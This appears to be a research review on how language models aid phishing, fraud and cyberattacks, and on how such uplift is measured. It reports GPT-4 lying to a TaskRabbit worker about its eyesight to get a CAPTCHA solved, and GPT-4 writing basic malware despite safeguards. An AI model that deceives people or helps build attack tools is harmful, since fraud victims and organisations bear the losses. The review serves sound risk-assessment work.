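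| Bommasani and colleagues | The user's purpose, when the model works as intended | Misuse | Test and audit models in public use much more rigorously |
| Mirsky and colleagues | What the attacker is trying to do | Social engineering, with information gathering beforehand | Show employees what to expect; improve the detection of faked voices and faces |
| Shevlane and colleagues | What the model can do | Deception and persuasion, but far below the "extreme" threshold | Test for these abilities during training and before release; require outside audits |
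| Kleinberg and colleagues | Threats, prevention measures and vulnerabilities | A threat: fraud, impersonation and social engineering | Add safeguards, then look for ways in which they fail |
| Derner and colleagues | The target of the attack | An attack on a third party: phishing | Don't rely on access controls, because authorized users can attack outsiders |
| Solaiman and colleagues | Effects on people and society | No category of its own; nearest to trustworthiness and autonomy | Evaluate the model by itself, then again where people use it |

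The cheapest remedy may be for the clerk to phone Martin on a number she already has before paying into a new account. Of the seven schemes, the one by Mirsky's team comes closest to this remedy, because the team wrote for the organizations that criminals attack. Most of the others focus mainly on the model, so they lead to remedies a developer could apply. A regulator who relied on them alone might spend years on model testing without asking how companies approve payments.

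### Are the categories too broad?

Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*, called taxonomies of harm "invaluable" for mapping the field but "too broad for individual risk assessments". For example, a company about to release a translation app learns little from being told that language models may facilitate fraud. A fraudster could use the app to write to a clerk in her own language, but if it only translates, he would still have to invent the story. An assistant that drafts replies and can read a user's old emails poses a different risk, yet both products come under the same taxonomy entry.

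"Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards" (2023) proposed a short document for each risk, so that assessors can choose the ones relevant to a particular product. Each card describes the risk, places it in existing taxonomies, lists who might be harmed and how, gives an example of a harmful output, and states what has to happen before any harm occurs. Some text, such as hate speech, can hurt people as soon as they read it. But if a scammer poses as Martin and messages a clerk to request a payment, the clerk has to believe the messages, have the authority to pay, and send the money before anyone checks. Each of these conditions suggests a place to intervene, which a heading such as "fraud" does not.

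The cards also have gaps. The proposal lists five groups who may be at risk: companies that provide models, developers, readers of the text, publishers of the text, and people the text describes. The clerk is a reader, and Martin might count as someone described, but the employer, who loses the money, doesn't fit easily into any of the five groups.

The criticism is fair, but it concerns a use for which a taxonomy was never enough. Bommasani and colleagues observed in 2021 that the effects of a specific system on specific users are easier to judge than those of a model that people might adapt to almost any use. The Risk Cards paper also relies on the taxonomies it criticizes. It reprints all 21 of DeepMind's entries and suggests using such categories to find the relevant cards quickly. DeepMind's researchers also moved toward context in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*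 (2023), which extends evaluation to the society, economy and natural environment around an AI system.

### Does overlap matter?

Solaiman and colleagues say that their main headings overlap, and Mirsky's team describe their seven groups as non-exclusive. Derner's team wanted mutually exclusive categories, but they also describe a chain of attacks that begins as an attack on the model and ends as an attack on a third party. In this chain, someone extracts information about a company's staff from a model, then has a model write a phishing email to one of them.

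Overlapping categories do little harm to a developer who wants a checklist, because it is better to consider the same fraud twice than to miss it. Overlap matters more to anyone counting incidents. An agency that recorded incidents by Shevlane's capabilities could count the false Martin under both deception and persuasion, while one that used Solaiman's headings might not count him at all. Their totals would not be comparable, and neither would show how many people had lost money.

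Dividing an attack into separate capabilities can also hide a danger. One team might find a model only fairly good at deception, and another might find it only fairly good at planning, without anyone testing a fraud that needs both. Shevlane and colleagues warned that the riskiest scenarios would combine several dangerous capabilities, and noted that the user or hired workers could supply some that the model lacks. For instance, the fraudster might do the research on Martin and leave only the conversation to the model.

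### Foresight without probabilities

A more serious complaint is that a list of harms doesn't show which ones are likely. Risk Cards distinguish harms from hazards, which are possible sources of harm, and from risks, which combine a harm's likelihood and severity. Bleach is a hazard and a chemical burn is a harm, but the risk depends on who is handling the bleach and how. By these definitions, most of what these papers call risks are hazards or harms.

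Shevlane's team used a rule of thumb that avoids estimating how likely misuse is. It treats a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developer's wishes. This is a sensible precaution when a single failure could kill thousands of people, but much less so for ordinary fraud. Nearly any model that writes well could help a fraudster, so assuming misuse would justify restricting them all.

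In their defense, the early taxonomies were meant to anticipate harms. Weidinger's group wanted developers to consider harms before they became common, when there would be few incidents from which to calculate a rate. Derczynski and colleagues, by contrast, made cards for their starter set only where they could find a documentable harm, and skipped risks that the literature mentioned but did not substantiate. That rule would have made it hard to include fraud by language model in 2021, when DeepMind's researchers could cite little evidence for it.

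This is a good answer to the complaint about breadth, since nobody can assess a product that doesn't exist yet. It is weaker on likelihood, because DeepMind's label "anticipated" is so vague that it could hardly be proved wrong. A rough ranking with stated reasons would have helped developers decide what to work on first. The panel survey by Mirsky's team had its faults, but it did produce a ranking that later readers could check.

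### What later classifications kept

Later work mostly sorts harms by capability, as Shevlane's team did, or follows the attacker's steps, as Mirsky's team did with ATT&CK. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) has a separate section on cyber offense, much as Shevlane's list has a separate entry for it. The section covers which tasks AI can do, how hard they are, and how much expertise an attacker still needs.

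For businesses, *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) covers the threats in roughly the order an attacker would act, starting with choosing a target and continuing with phishing and impersonation. This order makes the research on Martin and the messages to the clerk successive parts of one attack, which is closer to how the clerk's employer would experience it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) also draws on ATT&CK, in an attempt to supply the numbers the early lists lacked.

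Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) object to sorting by capability in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*. They argue that the usual measures overstate harm and credit the model with abilities that belong to the software around it. They studied an open-source framework in which small language-model agents work together through a shared memory, and concluded that offensive capability is a property of the model, the surrounding software and the test together. Shevlane's team had recommended testing models both with and without such software. If Riegler's team are right, a score for the model alone is a poor guide to what an attacker can do with it, and restricting access to the most capable models is necessary but not enough.

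## Which steps of an attack were language models expected to make easier?

The papers classified fraud differently but mostly agreed on which parts of an attack a language model might take over. For deception, these were writing fluently in any language, gathering facts about a target, tailoring messages in bulk, keeping up a pretext, and imitating a particular person's style. On the technical side, they were explaining known software weaknesses, writing and correcting code, and varying malware so that security programs don't recognize it.

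Making a step easier helps attackers only to the extent that the step limited them. If writing takes up 30% of the work in a fraud and a model does all of it, the other 70% remains, so the fraudster can attempt about 1.4 times as many frauds as before (1 divided by 0.7). If writing takes up 95% of the work, the fraudster can attempt 20 times as many. The early taxonomies identified steps that models might make easier but didn't estimate each step's share of the work, so readers couldn't work out how much easier a whole attack would become.

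### Fluent writing in any language

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) points out that many phishing emails used to be recognizable by their muddled reasoning, amateurish presentation or bad grammar. Writing better ones took time and required knowing the target's native language. According to *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), people in French-speaking Switzerland automatically dismissed phishing emails in Standard German. Swiss recipients also grew suspicious when someone who claimed to be Swiss wrote German without the usual local features. A model trained on Swiss media could add those features.

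Fluency probably matters less for generic phishing than it seems to. A criminal who can't write like a bank can copy one of the bank's real emails. A clumsy message may also save him work, because skeptical people don't reply to it. Good prose also doesn't hide a strange sender address.

An early demonstration, *Targeted Phishing Campaigns using Large Scale Language Models* (Karanjai, 2022), compared GPT-2, GPT-3, ChatGPT and Meta's open-weight model OPT with older text generators, using 100 samples from each model. The older generators wrote nothing that would pass for a real email, while GPT-3 and OPT could be convincing. They could also make mistakes, as when OPT asked students to return a survey by fax by "October 00th".

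The emails got past Gmail's and Outlook's filters when they came from a legitimate address. This is weak evidence because the samples printed in the paper are ordinary requests to fill in a university survey, which contain little that a filter would block. Karanjai called the result hardly surprising. The abstract also claims a high success rate in tricking people, but the paper describes no test on recipients.

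In 2026, poor command of a widely spoken language no longer holds an attacker back. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) described models as producing high-quality text in many languages at almost no cost.

### Gathering facts about a target

An attacker who wants to deceive an accounts clerk has to learn who her manager is, what the company buys and who is traveling that week. Hazell (2023), in *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, called this research stage labor-intensive and expected models to shorten it, since they can turn long, disorganized text into a short biography.

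But the models of that time knew only what was in their training text and what the user gave them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows the effect in its "system card", a developer's account of a model's risks and safeguards. Experts who tried GPT-4 on social engineering found that it did badly at listing targets and using recent information. It was no better than existing tools for reconnaissance, and they did not consider it a ready-made upgrade for social engineers. But when given background on a target, it drafted realistic messages. One tester used it within a normal phishing workflow to write to a company's employees.

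GPT-4 also tended to "hallucinate", meaning that it stated false things with confidence. An invented detail can make a fraudulent message less effective than a vague one, because the clerk may notice that it mentions the wrong trade fair.

This limit had mostly disappeared by 2026, because developers could connect models to web search. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, built a system that started from an email address, searched the web and wrote a short profile of the person, using open-weight models on the researchers' own computers. The system still depended on public information, so it would have little to summarize about a clerk who barely appears online. But a long profile may not be necessary, since the people who clicked most had a low to medium amount of public information.

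### Tailoring messages in bulk

If a model could tailor messages cheaply, attackers could target people who had never been worth the effort. Two demonstrations from the period became well known, but neither fully tested this possibility.

The earlier one came from Singapore's Government Technology Agency. *Turing in a Box* (Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2021), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, described three authorized phishing exercises. In each, one group got an email drafted by GPT-3 and edited by a person, and a group of the same size got one written by people. The team then sent a tailored message to recipients who had proved susceptible. To prepare it, they ran public profiles through a commercial service that advises recruiters and salespeople on how to approach someone, and gave the advice to GPT-3.

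| Exercise | Got the machine-drafted email | Got the human-written email | Got a machine-tailored follow-up | Got a human-tailored follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 117 | 117 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

The machine-drafted emails did significantly better than the human-written ones in two of the exercises and very slightly worse in the third, according to SC World's *AI-as-a-service tools craft spear-phishing emails with minimal human input*. With tailoring, up to 60% of recipients clicked. That figure represents three of the five recipients in exercise A, whom the team had picked because they were susceptible, so it is unclear whether the tailoring or the choice of recipients raised the rate. There was also no human-tailored message for comparison, because the human-written emails had done too badly in the opening round.

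The exercises are better evidence about how much work the model saves. GPT-3's drafts were fluent, and one aptly cited Singapore's data protection law. But the same draft contained an invented link, a deadline that had already passed and a blanked-out email address. Somebody had to correct these mistakes, though that took much less time than researching and writing the message from scratch. The team found that a model and an editor together were faster than people working alone.

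Hazell worked on a larger scale but did not send any messages. He had GPT-3.5 condense the Wikipedia pages of British members of parliament elected in 2019 into biographies, then generated tailored messages for more than 600 MPs. An email cost less than a cent with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with GPT-4. He estimated that Anthropic's Claude could write 1,000 emails for $10 in under two hours. Hazell had no formal training in cybersecurity, yet he completed the main steps in a few hours. He concluded that models reduce the mental effort, money and skill that attackers need.

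The emails had improved quickly from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-3's sample could have gone to any MP, while GPT-4 mentioned the recipient's career and family background. An open-weight model sometimes wrote about as well as GPT-3.5, but some of its emails were irrelevant. Hazell sent none of the emails and admitted that parts of them were exaggerated or contrived. MPs are also unusually easy subjects. Each has a Wikipedia page, and strangers write to them every day with concerns and reports to read, so a message from an unknown constituent raises no suspicion.

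Hazell did establish the price, which matters a great deal to the economic argument. In Cisco's illustration from 2011, a spear phishing message cost $10 and one in 500 found a victim, so a campaign paid only if the average victim was worth more than $5,000. Czybik and colleagues put the cost of an automatically tailored email at about three cents. If such emails worked as often as Cisco's, an attacker would break even at $15 per victim. If $1 of Cisco's $10 went on things a model can't do, such as obtaining addresses and getting messages delivered, the attacker would need $515 per victim. Either way, many ordinary people become worth attacking, though the attacker still has to get the money out through mules or some other route.

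In 2026, the cost of writing no longer limits tailoring, but quality still does to some extent. In Czybik's experiment, automatically tailored messages drew more clicks than generic ones but fewer than messages that people had tailored by hand.

### Keeping up a pretext

Keeping up a false identity takes a fraudster far more time than sending the opening message, because he has to answer every victim separately. Weidinger and colleagues described automatic sorting that could save some of this time, in which a model handles the first exchanges and picks out the people likely to be deceived.

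Such sorting is useful even if the program does it badly. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 500 replies, the program passes 50 people on to the fraudster, but its odd answers scare away four of the ten who would have paid. He earns 60% as much in a tenth of the time, which is six times as much per hour. He can use the time he saved for a bigger mailing.

Errors matter much more in a full pretext, because they accumulate over the conversation. If each message has a 99% chance of making sense, there is an 82% chance that all 20 messages the model sends in a conversation make sense. At 90% per message, the chance falls to 12%. GPT-4 was also limited by its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Once a conversation exceeds the window, the model can contradict its earlier messages.

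A language model could already keep up a short pretext, or false story, in 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit with early access to GPT-4, had the model ask a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model claimed to have trouble with its eyesight, and the worker helped. OpenAI presented this as an illustration, and it involved only one question from somebody who was being paid to help. A targeted company can ask harder questions or insist on a phone call.

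In 2026, phone calls and long conversations are less of an obstacle to attackers than they were. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey whose latest version covers work up to 2026, lists 56 studies of phishing text written by language models. It classes nine of these as conversational or voice phishing, four of them from 2025. In some, researchers built systems that carry on the spoken conversation automatically. The person being called can still defeat such a system by calling back on a known number.

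### Imitating a person's style

An impostor who wanted to sound like a particular colleague used to need many of that colleague's messages and the skill to imitate their style. Weidinger's group expected that further training a language model on someone's past messages would replace that skill. The impostor would still need the messages, which may be why this method has had less attention than the others.

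Karanjai described how attackers already imitated people's writing by hand. They got into someone's mailbox, studied the emails and wrote one in the same style. But an attacker who controls the mailbox can usually send from the real address, which is persuasive in itself. Public figures give speeches and write posts that anyone can imitate, though they may write differently to their staff.

Writing style could matter more if defenders began to check it. Hazell suggested that language models could compare an incoming email with earlier ones from the same contact and flag a change in style. A good imitation would pass that check but wouldn't hide a suspicious address. Current models can imitate a style from a few examples without further training, so skill at imitation no longer limits attackers in 2026, but access to examples still does unless the person writes a lot in public.

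### Explaining known weaknesses

When a software company announces a flaw, an attacker still has to understand it and write an "exploit", a program that takes advantage of it. Many would-be attackers can't do either. A model that explains the flaw in plain words might help them, though it also helps the people who have to repair the flaw. The GPT-4 system card illustrates this with a list of weaknesses the model found in a sample program, each with a suggested fix.

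OpenAI had already examined this route for Codex, its code-writing model. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* includes a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system might cause harm. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) later set out the framework behind it in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*. The framework covers technical, social, political and economic hazards.

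When OpenAI's researchers used Codex to look for flaws in code, it did worse than even rudimentary scanning tools, which check code against fixed rules. They found no case in which it gave better or faster results. But they expected sufficiently capable models to excel at finding the flaws such tools miss, which depend on what a program is for. For example, a payment system might let the wrong employee approve an invoice without breaking any general programming rule.

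Two years later, GPT-4 could explain some software flaws if the code fit in its context window. Outside experts hired by OpenAI found it poor at building exploits, and it was less effective than existing tools at discovering new flaws. GPT-4's system card described its abilities in this field as not vastly superior to those of earlier models, but as part of a trend toward lower costs for certain steps of an attack. The card also listed summarizing the data collected in an attack, a use missing from DeepMind's taxonomies, which could help someone who has stolen 50,000 emails find the few that are worth money.

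The finding about exploits was right for GPT-4 as OpenAI's experts tested it, but it was a poor guide to what people could soon do with the model. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), researchers set up GPT-4 as an agent with software tools and gave it descriptions of publicly known flaws. It exploited 87% of them, all but two. The other models and the two standard security tools they tried exploited none. GPT-4 had been updated since the system card, but having software tools and being able to work through many steps probably explain much of the difference from the earlier finding.

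In 2026, the difficulty of understanding and exploiting a known flaw limits attackers less than it did in 2023. Their success now depends on whether the organization has already installed the patch. Only trials with unskilled people can show how much they gain from language models in practice.

### Writing and correcting code

Kleinberg and colleagues expected language models to let criminals who couldn't program make their own malware, instead of having to buy it, copy it or find a partner. The Codex analysis was more detailed and less alarming about the models of its time. Codex was good at boilerplate, the routine code that experienced programmers write without much thought. It wasn't proficient at writing complete malicious programs and had trouble with some common kinds of attack code, but it could write parts of a larger program and had no difficulty with code that encrypts all the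 files in a folder.

Ransomware needs code that encrypts files, but so does software that protects private documents, so a developer can hardly refuse to supply it. Someone still had to combine that code with the other parts of the ransomware, and in 2021 this took most of the skill that the criminal lacked.

The researchers concluded that Codex gave attackers no particular advantage, because it was no more efficient or effective than conventional tools. They also consulted threat analysts and watched online forums, as OpenAI had done for GPT-3. Forum users were enthusiastic about training models on code, but nobody mentioned using one to develop malware. They were mostly interested in freely available models, which OpenAI could not monitor. The researchers also tested Codex on phishing pretexts and found no advantage over ordinary language models, since program code has little in common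 with persuasive letters.

By 2023, Hazell could get GPT-4 to write a basic malicious program, although it had been trained to refuse such requests. Most of the malicious code people were getting from chatbots was rudimentary, and he thought it was almost certainly weaker than what was already available online. But he also thought it plausible that models had made cybercrime easier for less skilled criminals. These views can both be right, because a beginner may get further with a weak program that a chatbot explains and corrects than with a strong one they don't understand.

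Codex could also help attackers who never use it. When asked to set up encryption, it often produced clearly insecure settings, such as keys that were too short. The researchers tested this on about 30,000 samples and saw no clear improvement in the larger models. If honest programmers accept such code without checking it, attackers will find more weak software to break into. None of the usual lists of malicious uses covers this, because the programmers mean no harm.

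In 2026, models write, test and correct complete programs, so they are no longer limited to separate parts. Attackers can already get ready-made tools, which still limits how much this helps them.

### Varying malware

Antivirus programs traditionally recognize malware by comparing files with previously caught samples. An attacker can evade this check by changing the malware's code while keeping its function. Malware that changes its own code this way is called polymorphic. Writing polymorphic malware took skill, and defenders could learn to recognize the variants it produced.

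The Codex researchers named this technique as the one possible exception to their reassuring conclusion. A language model rarely writes the same program twice, so its programs vary without anyone having to design the variation. The researchers thought a more capable model could conceivably advance the technique. This was a forecast, and the paper reports no experiment in which Codex produced malware that antivirus programs missed.

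There were reasons to doubt that using language models to vary malware code would matter much. Attackers already had ways to disguise their code, and defenders can watch what a program does when it runs instead of what its code looks like. Every version of a ransomware program, for example, still has to encrypt the victim's files. Defenders can also benefit from varying the software they protect, since an attack that works on one version may fail on another.

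*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* recommended limiting how fast customers could use the model and monitoring them for abuse. According to the paper, these measures would manage the threat in the near term but might not keep pace with more capable models. In 2026, the skill needed to produce many working versions of a program no longer limits attackers much, but security software that watches for suspicious behavior still does.

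## How can researchers tell whether a model has given an attacker real help?

A language model can write a convincing phishing email without giving an attacker real help, since a copy of a real bank's email might have caught just as many people. Hazell sent none of his model-written emails to members of parliament, so his study can't show whether they would have fooled more MPs than emails written by a person.

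*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) describes a similar case in biology, a 2023 exercise in which MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The exercise drew policymakers' attention, but nobody had checked whether the chatbot was more useful than Google. Follow-up studies that did check had less clear-cut results.

### Four separate questions

The claim that language models help attackers combines four questions, and a yes to one doesn't imply a yes to the others.

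| Question | Studies that can answer it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model do the task? | Expert testing; standard sets of test problems | Whether anyone gains from it |
| Does a person do better with the model than without it? | Randomized trials; field experiments; cost comparisons | Whether real attackers would behave like the participants |
| Do attackers use it? | Monitoring by developers; investigations; incident databases | Use that nobody detects |
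| Does harm rise as a result? | Figures on crime and losses; estimates of risk with and without AI | What else might have caused the change |

To assess how likely bad actors are to misuse a given system for a given purpose, Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University and Girish Sastry of OpenAI consider plausibility (whether the system can serve that purpose), performance (how well it does so) and observed use (whether people use it that way in practice). They treat the amount of harm mainly as something observed use can help estimate.

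Experts test plausibility by acting as attackers and trying to get the harmful result. One success is enough to show that the harm is plausible, but a failure is harder to interpret, because a better request or an extra software tool might bring out an ability that the testers missed, as happened with GPT-4's ability to exploit known flaws. Goldstein and Sastry suggest leaving a safety margin by counting a model as able to do a task if it comes close.

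To measure uplift, researchers need to test people, ideally in a randomized trial that assigns participants by chance to work with or without the model and compares the results. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, describes a biology trial that found less uplift than models' test scores might suggest. OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But when 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks, those with language models were not significantly more likely to complete all three core tasks than those with only the internet. There were signs that the models helped with individual steps. Some participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% never uploaded an image, which might have helped them diagnose problems. The trial did not involve computer crime, but a model's score on hacking puzzles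 could similarly overstate how much it helps a beginner.

Trials also have weaknesses. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people with experience of running them. One, who worked on a cybersecurity study, worried that the exercises might not resemble real networks. In studies of misuse, students or professionals have to stand in for criminals. A trial also has to limit participants to a few ways of attacking, so finding no uplift with those methods doesn't rule it out with others. The model can change too. In the cybersecurity study, the version the researchers planned to use began refusing more requests.

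A trial that measures only success can miss an attacker's main benefit, which may be less work. Goldstein and Sastry cite an experiment in which the political scientists Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators answered the machine-written letters only a few percent less often. The model gave no uplift if measured by replies alone, but someone who wanted to fake many letters from voters would accept slightly fewer replies in return for not having to write the letters.

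To find out whether attackers use a model, developers can monitor their own services, while journalists and other investigators can study criminal forums and leaked chats. Goldstein and Sastry recommend recording what attackers use the model for, who they are and how often they use it, because expectations are often wrong. In the 1980s, for example, US government analysts feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide their activities. Observed cases are also a biased sample. If careful attackers escape detection, a database of known incidents will mostly describe careless ones, and adding more cases of the same kind won't correct the bias.

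Harm is the hardest to establish. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, looked for a jump in phishing after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The FBI's complaint center recorded no notable increase in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away website addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda concluded that writing emails was probably not what limited phishing. That fits the economics of phishing, but the figures cover only the first year or so after ChatGPT's release and count attacks instead of money. If tailoring messages to their targets made each one more profitable, losses could rise while the number of attacks stayed the same.

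Where statistics can't isolate the effect of AI, researchers can try to model it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses past incidents and historical rates to estimate the risk without language models, then estimates the risk with them. The difference is the marginal risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies this approach to cyberattacks and separates increases in the effectiveness of attacks from increases in their number. Researchers still have to guess about each step, but the method makes them write their guesses down.

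### The six steps of the marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps that a complete argument about misuse should contain. They compared open-weight models with closed models and with older technology such as web search. They gave seven earlier studies full, partial or no credit for each step. Hazell's study was the one on spear phishing.

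To identify the threat, the analyst has to name the misuse, explain how it would work, and state who would attempt it and with what resources. Hazell got full credit for this because he described low-skilled attackers who plan a campaign and leave the writing to a model.

**Existing risk** is the harm this kind of attack already does without open-weight models. Hazell earned partial credit for giving examples of successful scams but didn't estimate the damage to society. Without such an estimate, it's hard to judge how much an increase would matter.

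Existing defenses include laws and technical measures such as spam filters. Hazell mentioned some defenses but hardly examined how well the protections in email services and operating systems work. Kapoor and colleagues gave him no credit on this point.

**Evidence of added risk.** An analyst who knows the existing risks and defenses can ask what risk the model adds. A filter that stops a suspicious link may stop it whether a person or a model wrote the email. Hazell got no credit on this point either, because he didn't examine whether open-weight models could help attackers get past existing defenses.

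**Ease of defending against the new risk.** Defenders will adapt, perhaps with language models of their own. Hazell received partial credit for discussing AI-based defenses and ways to govern models, but did not address whether existing defenses were enough.

The last step is to state the assumptions behind the conclusion and how it could be wrong. Kapoor and colleagues found no explicit discussion of either in Hazell's paper, which assumes, for example, that existing defenses would fail.

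So three of the six steps were missing: existing defenses, evidence of added risk, and assumptions. This seems a little harsh on Hazell, who set out to show what models could do and at what price, since a lower price is a form of uplift. But Kapoor and colleagues were consistent. They also gave no credit for evidence of added risk to a disinformation study that estimated savings on writing, partly because distributing propaganda probably costs more than producing it. Distributing phishing messages could also cost more than writing them.

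Six of the seven studies were incomplete. For example, a 2023 report by Seger and colleagues warned that open-weight models could help people create malware, but it didn't identify specific attackers or compare the models with information already online. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily flawed, but it can't establish by itself that open-weight models have increased the risk.

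They also applied the framework to software that searches for security flaws, and judged the marginal risk low. Attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the same tools first, and the researchers knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open-weight model. When they showed ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 the same faulty code, both found the flaw. Monitoring ChatGPT might not help much, because honest programmers ask the same question. The researchers made this judgment in February 2024, and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defense. It is therefore weak evidence about the models of 2026.

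Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework doesn't weigh the risks of releasing a model against the benefits and can't cover a risk nobody has thought of.

### Compared with what?

Uplift is the improvement in attackers' results when they use a model, so any figure for it depends on what resources the comparison group had. In a hypothetical test, researchers ask beginners to break into a practice network within a day, and 30 out of 100 succeed with a language model. Researchers can't calculate uplift from that result without the comparison group's success rate.

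| What the comparison group had | Successes without the model (of 100) | Successes with the model (of 100) | Apparent uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 2 | 30 | 28 more, or 15 times as many |
| A search engine | 18 | 30 | 12 more |
| Existing attack software | 30 | 30 | None |
| A human expert to consult | 45 | 30 | 15 fewer |

The same model could multiply an attacker's success by 15 compared with one alternative and add nothing compared with another. The best comparison depends on the attacker. For a teenager who knows nothing about attack software, it may be a search engine. A criminal gang probably has the software already and would use the model alongside it, so a trial should give the software to both groups and the model to only one.

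According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a sound finding should fit into one sentence that names the people and the task, the access they had, the size of the effect and its uncertainty, the comparison group, and the period. These details matter because organizations use "uplift" differently. The UK's AI institute has used it for help to bad actors, while OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next.

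Comparing a model with a search engine has also become less reliable. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations, warns that people in the comparison group may see AI-written answers in their search results or secretly use a chatbot at home. Either would make the model look less helpful than it is.

Even a clear comparison doesn't settle how much uplift is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one developer for setting its cyberattack threshold at "material uplift" beyond public research or tools without defining "material". Without a definition, it is unclear whether the 12 extra successes in the example would qualify.

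Developers sometimes compare a new model with their own previous one or with a competitor's, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Some European transport rules similarly require a new system to add no more risk than the existing state of the art. But if a rule allows even a small increase each time, the increases add up. If each of ten new models adds three successes per 100 beginners, no single release looks alarming, yet together they add 30. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this way of judging open-weight releases a "slippery slope". Comparing every model with the tools of 2019 would show the total, but it would also attribute to the newest model help that attackers could get from older ones. Developers should report both figures, because a decision about one release depends on what that model adds, while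 defenders have to prepare for the total.

### Should anyone wait for proof?

Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that lawmakers should go beyond existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects that such a demand can delay action indefinitely, as it did for tobacco and fossil fuels. Developers hold much of the evidence and have little reason to publish what makes them look bad. Good trials are also slow. The biology trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way.

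Bommasani and 16 co-authors, several of whom had also worked on the marginal-risk framework, asked for strong evidence specifically when a policy would be hard to reverse. That is a reasonable standard, because a ban on open-weight models could take useful tools away from defenders without reducing phishing, if the supply of website addresses or money mules is what limits phishers.

Casper and colleagues accept part of this. They distinguish rules on what developers may do with their systems from rules on how developers work, such as duties to assess risks, monitor use and report incidents. They argue that uncertainty can be a reason to postpone restrictions but is a reason to adopt reporting duties now, because these produce the missing evidence. Incident reports, for example, would help researchers learn whether attackers use models at all. This argument resolves most of the disagreement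 about models that a company runs on its own computers, because the company can tighten safeguards later. METR recommends building those safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed.

This works less well for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the files once they are released. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) still weigh the benefits of openness against marginal risk in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, but they recommend setting the warning levels in pre-release tests more cautiously than for closed models. A developer who followed this advice would sometimes hold back a model that later proved harmless.

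## Do phishing messages written by language models deceive more people?

Phishing is easier to test on people than most kinds of cybercrime. Universities and companies already send their staff harmless phishing emails as training, so researchers can have a language model write some of them and compare how many recipients click the links. In the trials so far, tailored messages written by models have drawn more clicks than generic phishing. Compared with messages by skilled human writers, model-written messages have ranged from clearly less effective to slightly more effective.

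### Two trials with GPT-4

*Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 trial with 112 people recruited through flyers and mailing lists at universities. The researchers told the volunteers to expect targeted marketing emails and randomly divided them into four groups. Each group received a different email offering a Starbucks gift card. The first was a real phishing email from the internet, and GPT-4 wrote the second. The researchers wrote the third by hand using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a deceptive email credible, relevant and similar to what the reader is used to. For the fourth, they applied the same rules to a GPT-4 draft.

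| Version | Clicked, of all recipients | Clicked, of active recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Existing phishing email | 19% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 44% |
| Experts using the V-Triad | 69% | 79% |
| GPT-4 with the V-Triad | 43% | 81% |

The columns differ because only 77 people answered the follow-up questions. The right-hand column leaves out everyone who neither clicked nor answered, since they may not have checked their email. But some of them may have recognized the message as phishing and deleted it, so the true rates probably lie between the two columns.

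Each group had about 28 people and received a single email, so the trial compared four particular emails more than four ways of writing. The experts' hand-written version greeted recipients by name and mentioned their university, which GPT-4's version didn't name. Some of the experts' lead may have come from those details rather than better prose. All four versions had a footer explaining that the email came from a research study and not from Starbucks, so many of the people who clicked probably hadn't read that far.

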